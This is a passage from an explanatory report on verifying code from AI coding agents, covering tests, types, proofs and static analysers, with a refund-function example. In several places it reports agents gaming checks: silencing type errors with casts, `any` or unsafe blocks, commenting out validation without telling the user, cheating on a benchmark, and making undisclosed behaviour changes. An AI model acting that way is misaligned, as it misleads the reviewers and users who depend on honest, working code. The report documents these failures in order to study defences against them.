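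The tests also missed changes in behaviour. In 14 of the 30 changes, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the tests never tried, and the pull request did not mention the difference. One new search routine failed to find a key if the keys were inserted in descending order. In a permission check, the new code let a failed condition on a lower-level role hide a permission that the role should have inherited.

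Qi and colleagues picked changes that they could build and measure in isolation, which favours small ones, so these proportions may not hold for agents' work in general. But all 30 changes had been merged, and re-running their tests on the old code would have been an easy check.

### When are tests strong enough?

Tests give the strongest evidence when the expected behaviour was fixed before the agent began and covers most of what the program does. An old, thorough test suite can meet both conditions when the change should not alter behaviour, as with a clean-up or a translation into another programming language. Other people wrote those tests years earlier, so the agent's misunderstanding of the task cannot have shaped them. The team should run the whole suite, since Wang and colleagues found 68 patches that failed only when they did so. It should also measure the mutation score for the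 code being changed, since a large suite may still check little.

A working reference program is stronger still, because it defines the correct output and nobody has to guess what a vague description meant. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, it has 25 programs, and a model's version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never sees.

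Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, the best result among the models tested, but no model solved any of the largest tasks. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so accepting programs that pass nearly all tests would let in many unfinished ones.

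The researchers cannot rule out that the models remembered some of the original code. This makes the scores weaker evidence of the models' skill, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to use a program, because a remembered program that gives the right output is still correct. However, the hidden tests check only a sample of the program's behavior, and code that gives the right output can be hard to read or insecure.

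The shop has no older refund program to compare with, and its existing tests cover other features. Tests of the new function therefore have to come from the written task or from someone who knows how the shop works. An agent that writes tests from the task alone could catch fault (c) if it thinks to try a second refund. It has no reason to test the 30-day deadline (fault (f)), and a test that expects a refund on a two-month-old order to succeed would make the fault look like a requirement.

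## Which errors can type systems and proofs rule out?

Tests check a program on only some of its inputs. Type checkers and proofs work from the code itself, and their conclusions hold for every input. However many random tests pass, a shop can only put an upper limit on how often its refund function fails. A proof that refunds never exceed the payment rules out that failure, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But types and proofs cover only the properties that somebody specified, whereas a fuzzer can find a crash that nobody anticipated.

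### Cents and euros as separate types

The refund function already has types, but a type checker could still miss fault (a), the mix-up of cents and euros. The amount is a whole number. If the payment library takes a `float`, a number that can have decimals, Python's typing rules also accept a whole number, so the checker reports no error.

The shop can give each unit a type of its own:

```python
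Cents = NewType("Cents", int)
Euros = NewType("Euros", float)

def to_euros(amount: Cents) -> Euros:
    return Euros(amount / 100)

def send_refund(payment_id: str, amount: Euros) -> None: ...
```

If `refund` takes its amount in `Cents`, passing that amount straight to `send_refund` is now a type error, whatever the number is. The agent has to write `to_euros(amount)` instead. In a compiled language such as Rust, the faulty version would not compile. Python ignores type hints when it runs a program, so a Python team has to run a type checker separately and reject code that fails.

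Somebody still has to know that the payment service takes euros. If the agent mistakenly declares the parameter as `Cents`, the type checker will miss the error, just as the tests with the stand-in did. It would also miss an error inside `to_euros`, such as dividing by 10 instead of 100. But a person can compare these few lines with the payment service's documentation, and once they are correct, they protect every call to the service in the codebase.

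### Ways around the checker

An agent could also remove the type error by writing `Euros(amount)`, which relabels the number without dividing it by 100. The checker would accept this, and the code would have fault (a) again.

Most type systems have such escape hatches. A cast makes the checker treat a value as another type without proof that it is one. A value of type `any` (`Any` in Python) can go anywhere, and the checker doesn't check what the program does with it. Suppression comments turn off errors. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, `@ts-expect-error` does this for the next line. Rust's `unsafe` blocks let the programmer do a few things that the compiler cannot check.

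Escape hatches such as `Any` have legitimate uses. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) found eight patterns in how 221 Python projects use `Any`. The type greatly weakens checking, but it lets a team add types to an old program gradually. Python's type checkers can also miss errors in code without escape hatches. They are neither sound nor complete, meaning they accept some programs with type errors and reject some without any. *An Enumerative Embedding of the Python Type System in ACL2s* (2025), a paper on testing Python code against its types, gives an example in which two popular checkers, mypy and pytype, reported no errors in a faulty function.

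Coding agents seem to use the escape hatches more than people do. In a 2026 study of TypeScript pull requests, agents were more prone than people to use `any` and made more use of advanced type features, including ones that skip the checks. Even so, maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests at 1.8 times the rate of people's. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that models translating C programs into Rust frequently wrap code in an unsafe block when the compiler rejects it. Public code contains many such blocks for models to learn from, and adding one is enough to silence the error.

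An agent can also remove the code that the type checker flagged. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a collection of failures by coding agents, describes an agent that resolved a type mismatch by commenting out the validation logic without telling the user. The program then passed the type checker but no longer checked its input.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a defence against this for one task, adding types to old projects. Types have no effect when the program runs, so the agent's edits should not change its behaviour. After every edit, the tool translates the code into plain JavaScript, which has no types, and compares the result with the original. Any difference means the agent changed more than types. If the agent cannot fix an error without changing behaviour, it adds a suppression comment, and it marks real bugs for a person to look at.

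Type errors that stay visible are less of a problem. *Opera* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a function in an email program accept any text as a label. The compiler reported two errors. The agent fixed one, then started searching another file while the other error remained. A second model, acting as a critic, directed it back to that error and suggested a repair that did not bypass the type checker. Even without the critic, a gate that rejects code with type errors would have blocked the unfinished change.

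Model developers can also prevent many type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) restricted models to output that could still become a well-typed program. This cut TypeScript compile errors by 75.3% on one set of short programming problems and 52.1% on another, and the models also solved more of the problems. A team that relies on types should therefore worry less about the errors its checker reports than about new casts, suppressions, `any` types and unsafe blocks. A linter can list most of these in each pull request.

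### How many real bugs would types have caught?

JavaScript has no type declarations, so researchers can add them to old code and see which bugs a checker would have found. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) took 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They restored the code as it stood just before each fix, added types around the faulty part, and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Flow. Each checker caught 60 of the bugs (15%), and together they caught 63.

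These bugs had already survived whatever testing and review the projects did, so the 15% comes on top of what those checks caught. It also leaves out mistakes that a checker would have flagged as the programmer typed. But Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was and could add exactly the types that exposed it. A team that writes vaguer types would catch fewer bugs. The checker's strictness also matters. A new option that made programmers deal with missing values raised the number of bugs TypeScript could detect by 58%.

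Of the bugs that neither checker could detect, 78% came from misunderstanding or wrongly implementing what the program was supposed to do. Fault (c), the second partial refund, is this kind of bug. The second most common kind was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, because the checkers did not distinguish one piece of text from another.

*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with mypy on 210 Python projects. Mypy could have prevented 15% of the defects that developers fixed as errors, and 11% when the count included other kinds of change request. It most often caught code that failed to handle a missing value. In one project, when a database search found no matching record, the program passed the missing result to a function that needed a record. Mypy usually missed defects whose repair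 required new code or a different value.

Comparisons of whole projects are less encouraging. Bogner and Merkel's *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) found that TypeScript applications on GitHub were not less prone to bugs than JavaScript ones, and that their bugs took on average more than a day longer to fix. Projects that used `any` less scored slightly better on the other quality measures, but not on bugs. But teams that choose TypeScript may build more complicated applications or keep better records of their bugs. The two experiments compare the same code with and without types, so they are better evidence of what a type checker can find.

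### Memory safety in Rust

The strongest results for types concern memory errors. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a block of memory or use a block after releasing it, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take over devices. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program may read, change or release each piece of data, and rejects code that breaks the rules.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, as Google wrote more of the system in Rust (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million lines, and Google caught it before release.

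One vulnerability is very little data, but chance alone cannot explain the gap. If 5 million lines of Rust contained 4.7 vulnerabilities on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing one or none. That gives an upper limit of about 0.95 per million lines, roughly a thousand times below the C and C++ rate. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that people have had longer to find the flaws in the old code. Some flaws in the Rust code are probably still undiscovered, but it is hard to believe there are thousands of them.

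About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. If those 200,000 lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they should have produced around 200. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons they haven't: unsafe blocks leave most of Rust's checks on, programmers keep them small and separate, and reviewers examine them more closely. The one near-miss was an overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Android's memory allocator puts protected areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash that an attacker could not exploit.

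A function with a "safe" interface can also hide unsafe code, often a call to an old C library. The compiler then relies on the programmer's claim that the wrapper is sound, meaning that no safe use of it can corrupt memory. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports on agents that audited such wrappers. Almost all the bugs they reported were real, but several audits together found more than any one did.

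Google's programmers still review Rust code, but the reviews take less work. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size and need about 20% fewer revisions. Developers also roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust code can still be wrong in other ways. For example, a refund function written in Rust could still contain fault (c), the second partial refund.

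### What a machine-checked proof consists of

To rule out fault (c), the shop needs a specification, the code, a proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the result to mean anything. It includes the checker, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. It also includes the specification, because nothing checks that it describes the right behavior.

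In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a refund function might look like this:

```dafny
method Refund(order: Order, amount: nat) returns (ok: bool)
  modifies order
  ensures ok <==> old(order.refunded) + amount <= order.paid
  ensures ok ==> order.refunded == old(order.refunded) + amount
  ensures !ok ==> order.refunded == old(order.refunded)
{
  ok := order.refunded + amount <= order.paid;
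  if ok { order.refunded := order.refunded + amount; }
}
```

The lines that start with `ensures` are the specification, and the part in braces is the code. `paid` is a fixed number of cents, and `old` means the value before the call. The first line requires the function to accept a request exactly when the earlier refunds plus the new amount do not exceed the payment. The second requires an accepted request to add its amount to the record, and the third requires a refused request to change nothing.

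These three lines imply that no sequence of requests can refund more than the payment. Let P be the payment and Rₖ the total refunded after k requests. At the start, R₀ = 0, which is at most P. Suppose that Rₖ ≤ P and a customer asks for a further amount a. If the function accepts, the first line guarantees that Rₖ + a ≤ P, and the second that Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ + a, so Rₖ₊₁ ≤ P. If it refuses, Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ, which is still at most P. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests.

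### A wrong specification can have a valid proof

Suppose the specification had only this line:

```dafny
  ensures ok ==> amount <= order.paid
```

This specification requires that no accepted refund is larger than the payment. The agent's original check meets that requirement, so the proof checker would accept the proof and fault (c) would remain.

A specification can also be too weak to rule out a function that does nothing useful. If it required only that total refunds never exceed the payment, a function that refused every request would satisfy it.

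The full three-line version also has gaps. It covers the shop's record of the refund but not the money itself, so fault (a) could survive outside the verified function. It also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If the real shop handled two at once, both might read a record of zero refunds and go through.

### What testers found in verified software

Verification has worked on substantial programs, including seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. A proof shows that CompCert's main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it compiles.

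"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreements. They reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tried, including the formally verified CompCert. In six cases, CompCert silently produced a program that gave a wrong answer, and all six errors were in parts at the front of the compiler that the proof did not cover. Two other failures came from the proof's model of the processor, which lacked a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the oversized number.

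Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, which optimise the code, but it found bugs in the same stages of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it had found no case in which the development version of CompCert produced incorrect code. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to earlier bug reports.

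In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read the code of three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers, and tested them with disturbed networks and disks. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that links the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
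| Specification | 2 | No rule against carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The hidden command is an injection flaw, like fault (b) in the refund function, and it was in a system with a proof. Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. The bug in the build tool was worse in one respect, because it made the tool pass any program, including one that asserted something false.

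IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests shows how a gap in a specification can go unnoticed. The system did discard duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this behavior off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. Both sides may have a point, but a programmer who expected the usual guarantee and read only "verified" would have been misled. In the refund function, a repeated request could refund the customer twice.

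Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching, although such mistakes are common in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, objected to that comparison. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and the study doesn't show that. The Csmith results come closer because every compiler was given the same kind of test, but the compilers also took different amounts of effort to build.

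### Can AI systems write the proofs?

Proofs have been rare mainly because experts take a long time to write them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models can write them. Given a formal specification, a model had to write a program and a proof that passed the checker. The success rate was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. All the models together solved only 7.6% of one group of Lean tasks, taken from a numerical library.

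The differences have partly practical causes. Verus requires proofs about machine-level details, such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. Models had mostly seen Lean used for mathematics, and the test let them check the state of an unfinished proof only five times, whereas a human author sees it constantly. The best models were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so these rates are now a poor guide to what models can do. The researchers expected the rate on the numerical library tasks to rise significantly within two years, as newer models trained on the Lean feature those tasks use and Lean's automatic proof tools improved.

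If models become reliable at writing proofs, proofs could become a routine requirement for accepting code. Failed attempts are harmless because the checker rejects them, and nobody has to read the proof that passes. Many objections to trusting an agent's tests do not apply to a proof.

Moreira, the chief executive of Quint, which makes a formal specification language, told TechRadar in *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'* that formal verification is probably the strongest tool available against attackers. She added that verifying all of a company's code is still infeasible, and that attackers can get in through the parts without proofs. Her business would gain from a more optimistic forecast, which makes her caution more credible. She also suggests using formal models to generate test scenarios.

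Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, argues that verifying a design does not verify the code that runs. Many teams verify only a model of their design, and whoever then writes the program, human or AI, can implement it incorrectly. This objection is weaker when the proof covers the code itself, as it does in Dafny. Antithesis also points out that specifications are rarely complete, and better proof-writing does not fix that. The benchmark gave the AI models their specifications, but most business software has no written specification, and an AI model that derives one from the code may treat the code's faults as correct behavior.

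### What a person still has to read

With types and proofs in place, a reviewer can skip much of the code but has to read the statements that the checkers accept without verifying.

| Fault in the refund function | What could rule it out | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Cents and euros | Separate types | The payment service takes euros, and the conversion is right |
| (b) Injection flaw | A type for database commands that keeps customers' text separate | No cast bypasses the type |
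| (c) Second partial refund | Proof | The specification counts earlier refunds |
| (d) Stranger's order | A type for "order of this customer" that only the ownership check can create | The check compares the right customers |
| (e) Copied helper | Neither | |
| (f) Missing deadline | Proof, once someone writes the rule | The rule is there |

Proof languages have escape hatches too. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, so reviewers should look for it as they would for a cast or an unsafe block.

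Reviewing only the code where verified parts meet everything else can mean far less reading. Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each and found the bugs in these connecting parts, which typically came to a few hundred lines. Tests can help there too, and the researchers' own testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Teams can also test a specification by planting faults in the code and checking that the proof fails, which is mutation testing with a proof in place of the tests. If someone deletes the line that records a refund and the verifier still passes the function, the specification is missing a rule. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification write these checks, which makes the checks somewhat independent of it.

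A specification that is shorter than the code should also make omissions easier to notice. Someone from the shop's refunds desk could read three lines about amounts and ask why the 30 days are missing, but would be less likely to ask that about a page of Python. This depends on who is reading and what they expect to find. Fonseca and colleagues are specialists who were looking for gaps, and even they did not find it obvious at first that IronFleet's specification allowed the same request to run twice.

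## How many known vulnerabilities do static analysers find?

A proof needs a specification, and most teams don't have one. Static analysers for security, called SAST tools, instead come with ready-made rules that each describe a common programming mistake. The shop could run hundreds of these rules on the refund function without writing a specification. But the rules only work for mistakes that look much the same in every program, and the tools miss many of those too.

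### Following a customer's text to the database

Fault (b), the injection flaw, is the kind of mistake that such rules describe best. Analysers look for it with taint tracking, which follows untrusted values through a program. Suppose the shop's website calls the refund function like this:

```python
def refund_page(request):
    order_id = request.form["order_id"]
    amount = int(request.form["amount"])
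    return refund(order_id, amount)
```

1. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program. The analyser's list of sources includes `request.form`, because anyone can type anything into a web form, so it marks `order_id` as tainted.
2. Propagation carries the mark along. `refund_page` passes the order number to `refund`, which joins it to the text of a database command. Text with a tainted piece in it is tainted too.
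3. A sanitiser is an operation that makes a value harmless, and the analyser then removes the mark. Converting the amount with `int` does this, since a whole number cannot contain a command. Nothing sanitises the order number.
4. A sink is a place where a tainted value can do damage. `db.fetch_one` carries out whatever command it receives, so the analyser raises an alarm when the tainted text arrives there.

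The usual repair keeps the customer's text out of the command:

```python
order = db.fetch_one("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
```

The database now receives the command and the order number separately and treats the number only as data, so the alarm goes away.

Each step depends on the tool's lists. If `db` is the shop's own wrapper around a database library, the analyser reports nothing unless its lists include `fetch_one` as a sink or it can trace the value into the wrapper.

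### Why a missing ownership check leaves no pattern

To repair fault (d), which lets a customer trigger a refund on a stranger's order, the agent would add two lines:

```python
if order.customer_id != current_customer.id:
    raise RefundError("not your order")
```

Without the lines that check whether the order belongs to the customer, the function looks like ordinary code. Taint tracking doesn't help, because the function is supposed to look up an order by the number that the customer typed. In some places the check would be wrong. Staff who handle complaints have to refund other people's orders, and so does a program that refunds everyone after a cancelled event. Whether the check is missing depends on the shop's policy about who may refund what, and that policy isn't written in the code.

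The shop could write its own rule, such as requiring every page for customers to call a `require_owner` function before it uses an order. An analyser can enforce that rule, but only after someone has thought of it and decided where it applies.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven tools on known vulnerabilities. Together, the tools found all 4 high-severity injection flaws but only 3 of the 14 access-control vulnerabilities.

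### Missed faults against false alarms

No algorithm can work out, for every program, which paths it can take and what values it can produce, so analysers approximate and are sometimes wrong. If the order number passes through a function called `clean`, an analyser that treats the result as safe will miss the fault when `clean` doesn't work, while one that ignores `clean` will raise a false alarm when it does.

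Li and colleagues found that a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can miss unsafe file paths. The rule looks for paths that users control, because a path containing `../` can lead out of the folder users are meant to stay in. It treats a path as safe once the program has checked or cleaned it in any way. A program that deletes every `../` satisfies the rule, but an attacker can type `..././`, and deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../` behind.

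Makers of commercial tools mostly accept that their tools will miss faults. This was controversial among researchers around 2000 but has since become close to standard, according to AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later*, a summary of a paper by the developers of the analyser Coverity. People notice false alarms every day but seldom find out which faults a tool missed.

Suppose a codebase contains 40 real vulnerabilities and a tool raises 200 alarms, of which 12 point to different real vulnerabilities. The recall is 12/40, or 30%, and the precision is 12/200, or 6%. Someone has to check about 17 alarms for each real vulnerability found. At ten minutes an alarm, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours, including about 31 hours on false alarms. The tool still misses 28 vulnerabilities.

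The team might then switch off the noisiest rules and get 50 alarms, 8 of them real. Precision rises to 16%, but recall falls to 20%. Adding a second tool would probably raise recall but also produce more false alarms.

### Tests on real vulnerabilities

Researchers measure recall using known vulnerabilities, usually from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. They run the tools on the code as it was before the fix and count how many of the flaws the tools flag. As with Fagan's inspections, this leaves out undiscovered flaws, and researchers have to decide what counts as a find.

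*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free tools and a commercial one on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The commercial tool did best, finding 53% of the vulnerabilities if any warning in any affected function counted, and 20% if the tool had to flag every affected function and identify the right class of weakness. Under the lenient count, the best combination of tools found 70%. That was 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool found alone, but the combination also flagged about 8,300 more functions, or roughly 240 for each extra vulnerability. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions had a known vulnerability.

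Li and colleagues used a stricter count on 165 Java programs with one known vulnerability each. A tool had to flag the right method and report the right kind of weakness, and the researchers checked the matches by hand. The best of the seven tools, Horusec, found 21 vulnerabilities (12.7%), and all seven together found 48 (29.1%). Horusec works mainly by searching for text patterns, yet it found more than tools that trace how data moves through a program. Similarly, Lipp and colleagues found that Flawfinder, which mostly looks for calls to risky functions, did about as well as CodeQL in some of their tests.

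Unlike those two studies, *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested tools on code as a reviewer receives it, using 815 changes that had each contributed to a vulnerability in a C or C++ project. Flawfinder, the best of five tools, gave a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, and the five tools combined did so for 78%. However, at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. In half of the changes, the vulnerable functions totalled at least 114 lines, and a tool that warns about every risky call will flag many functions of that length by chance.

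Recall is much lower for ordinary Java bugs. Habib and Pradel's *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018) tested three analysers, SpotBugs, Error Prone and Infer, on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that programmers had fixed. Together the tools located 4.5% of them, according to *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019). That paper also tried SpotBugs on bugs confined to a single statement. SpotBugs flagged the right line for about 12% of them, but with every warning switched on it reported more than 200 million possible bugs. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes another test, in which SpotBugs found one bug in a sample of 320. Many ordinary bugs are like fault (c), the second partial refund, where the code is wrong only because of what this particular program should do.

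| Source | Known faults | Tools | Best single tool | Tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and Pradel | Java bugs of all kinds | 3 | | 4.5% |
| Lipp and colleagues | 192 vulnerabilities, mostly in C | 6 | 20% to 53% | 31% to 70% |
| Li and colleagues | 165 Java vulnerabilities | 7 | 12.7% | 29.1% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues | 815 changes behind vulnerabilities in C and C++ | 5 | 52% | 78% |

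The highest figures in the table come from the most lenient counts. When the tools had to identify the right kind of weakness in the right place, even the combinations of tools missed most of the vulnerabilities.

### Why the tools do better on artificial programs

Many evaluations use synthetic suites, which are collections of small programs with planted flaws. Lipp and colleagues report that Infer finds 79% of the vulnerabilities in one such suite, Juliet, although it was among the weakest tools on the real programs they tested. Li and colleagues also ran their seven tools on a synthetic suite. Contrast did best on it, with an F1 score of 84.4% (F1 combines recall and precision into one number), but found only one of the 165 real vulnerabilities.

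Planted flaws are simpler than real ones. In one synthetic program, the code reads a value from a cookie and uses it a few lines later to open a file. In a similar real vulnerability, one method stores the path inside an object and another reads it back later. The analyser has to follow the value from method to method and also detect that the clean-up in between is inadequate.

The tools had rules for most of the real flaws they missed. Of the 117 vulnerabilities that none of the seven Java tools found, 90 were of kinds the tools had rules for, but the rules weren't good enough. Another 24 were of kinds that static analysis struggles with, such as exhausting a server's memory, and only 3 had no relevant rule in any tool. This tempers a more hopeful estimate by Mehrpour and LaToza, who rewrote defects from manual reviews as rules and concluded that static analysis might detect up to three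 quarters of them, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023). Their estimate may be too high in practice because a rule written for a known defect may not catch the next defect of that kind.

Not every study finds a gap between artificial and real code. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found no significant difference between the two, and the top tools it tested did well on both. Flaws in Android apps may follow more regular patterns, since the apps all use the same system functions. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023) found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely with the test program and the class and complexity of the bug. A team therefore can't assume its tools will match a published recall figure.

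### Alarms that stay after the repair

An alarm about a vulnerability should disappear once someone repairs the code. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on the repaired programs. SpotBugs, with a security plug-in, had correctly flagged 17 of the vulnerable methods, but it raised the same alarm on 16 of them after the repair.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, did this on a much larger scale, with 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They ran three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one configuration of Semgrep. They compared the tools using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable version has more alarms than a randomly chosen repaired one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect tool would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. All seven setups scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

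Newer releases of CodeQL flagged more of the vulnerable versions, and their F1 scores more than doubled, but they also flagged more of the repaired versions, and that increase was nearly as large. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow on one line. The repair rejected an invalid request elsewhere in the code and left that line unchanged, so the warning remained. A study that tested only the vulnerable version might have counted the warning as a detected vulnerability.

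Tang and colleagues may underrate the tools somewhat. They counted any alarm in a changed file, and a repaired file can still contain other real flaws. In the cases where scores had dropped most, they found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL alarms touched a line the repair had changed. But analysers often flag the place where an error shows up rather than the line that causes it. Lipp and colleagues give an example in which no tool flagged the faulty line but three flagged its consequences further down. That doesn't explain, though, why the repaired versions got about as many alarms as the vulnerable ones.

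The study also found that every Semgrep run reported success, but in 79% of cases the log contained parsing errors or timeouts. Semgrep may therefore not have analysed all the code in those cases, and an automated gate that checks only the final status would let the changes through.

### Working but insecure code from agents

Weak analysers would matter less if agents rarely wrote vulnerable code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark to measure how often they do. They searched open-source Python projects for features that a programmer had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature, had a language model describe what it should do without mentioning security, and asked agents to implement it. Each task has functional tests and separate security tests, all based on tests that the projects' programmers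 wrote.

The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, but code that also passed the security tests for only 11.8%. So 79.3% of the working solutions were vulnerable, and a team that relied only on functional tests would have merged them.

Endor Labs, a security company, has since run newer agents on an extended version of the benchmark. In June 2026, the best result on its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0% secure, for GPT-5.5. In September, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported large improvements. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

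| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

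(Compagna gives 36.9% for Fable 5.1, in a post published the same day.) Endor Labs sells tools for securing agents' code, so it gains if the gap looks wide. It has also had to correct earlier scores. According to its *Recall, not reasoning*, cheating by some agents and flaws in the scoring had inflated some results. But an academic test found a similar gap. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced working code for 93.0% of the tasks and secure code for 28.5%.

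Every task is one that a programmer once got wrong, so these figures can't show how often agents write vulnerable code in general, or that agents are worse than people.

Suppose a team uses GPT-6 Astra on work like this and merges whatever passes the functional tests and a set of analysers. Of 100 working solutions, 58 are vulnerable. If the analysers caught 29% of those, as the seven tools together did in Java, the team would merge 41 vulnerable solutions and 42 secure ones, even if the analysers raised no false alarms. The share caught in Python could be quite different, but it would have to be far higher to make merging this way safe.

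Security instructions help agents in some settings. In a talk on SusVibes, Zhao reported that hints about the likely weakness raised the share of secure code by only about 3 points and lowered the share of working code by up to 7. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a general instruction to follow good security practice made a substantial difference when agents wrote server programs from scratch. In the same paper, agents wrote less secure code when the code around it was insecure, and this held for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the C and C++ tasks. If the shop's other functions paste order numbers into database commands, an agent is more likely to do the same, so a vulnerability that an analyser misses could lead to others.

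Asking an agent to fix vulnerabilities afterwards isn't reliable either. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and no agent fully solved more than 30%. Feedback from successful attacks looks more promising. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a model attacks the functions the agent has just changed, checks the result, and sends any successful attack back to the agent for another repair, up to five times. This increased the share of secure code in every setup the paper reports and mostly kept the code working. A verified attack also takes less human judgement to assess than a static analyser's alarm.

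Fault (d) remains difficult for both agents and analysers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks. The agents completed most of the tasks but secured few, and they almost never secured those where the weakness depended on an unstated policy.

### Alarms in everyday use

Programmers can stop paying attention to a tool with low precision. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can make the tool's recall in use lower than its recall in a test. At a precision of 6%, a team that opens 50 alarms will find three real vulnerabilities on average, and it may well ignore the fifty-first alarm.

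Haldar's *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* describes a trial in which the academic Bill Pugh ran his tool FindBugs on Google's Java code and found a large number of bugs. Google now uses a "Not useful" button in its review tool to limit alarm fatigue. The clicks only measure how many of the alarms programmers find useful, and don't count the vulnerabilities that the analysers miss. Switching off a noisy analyser also means missing any real faults it would have found. A company can therefore have analysers that its programmers like without knowing what share of vulnerabilities they catch.

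Reviewers can also use warnings to decide where to look first. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated the effect of starting with the functions that had warnings when a reviewer has time for only a quarter of the changed lines. Precision improved by up to 12% and recall by up to 5.6%, and the reviewer would read up to 13% less harmless code before reaching a vulnerable function. These gains are modest, and no actual reviewers took part. The analysis took between 20 seconds and 45 minutes on average, depending on the tool, and most changes wait at least that long for a reviewer anyway.

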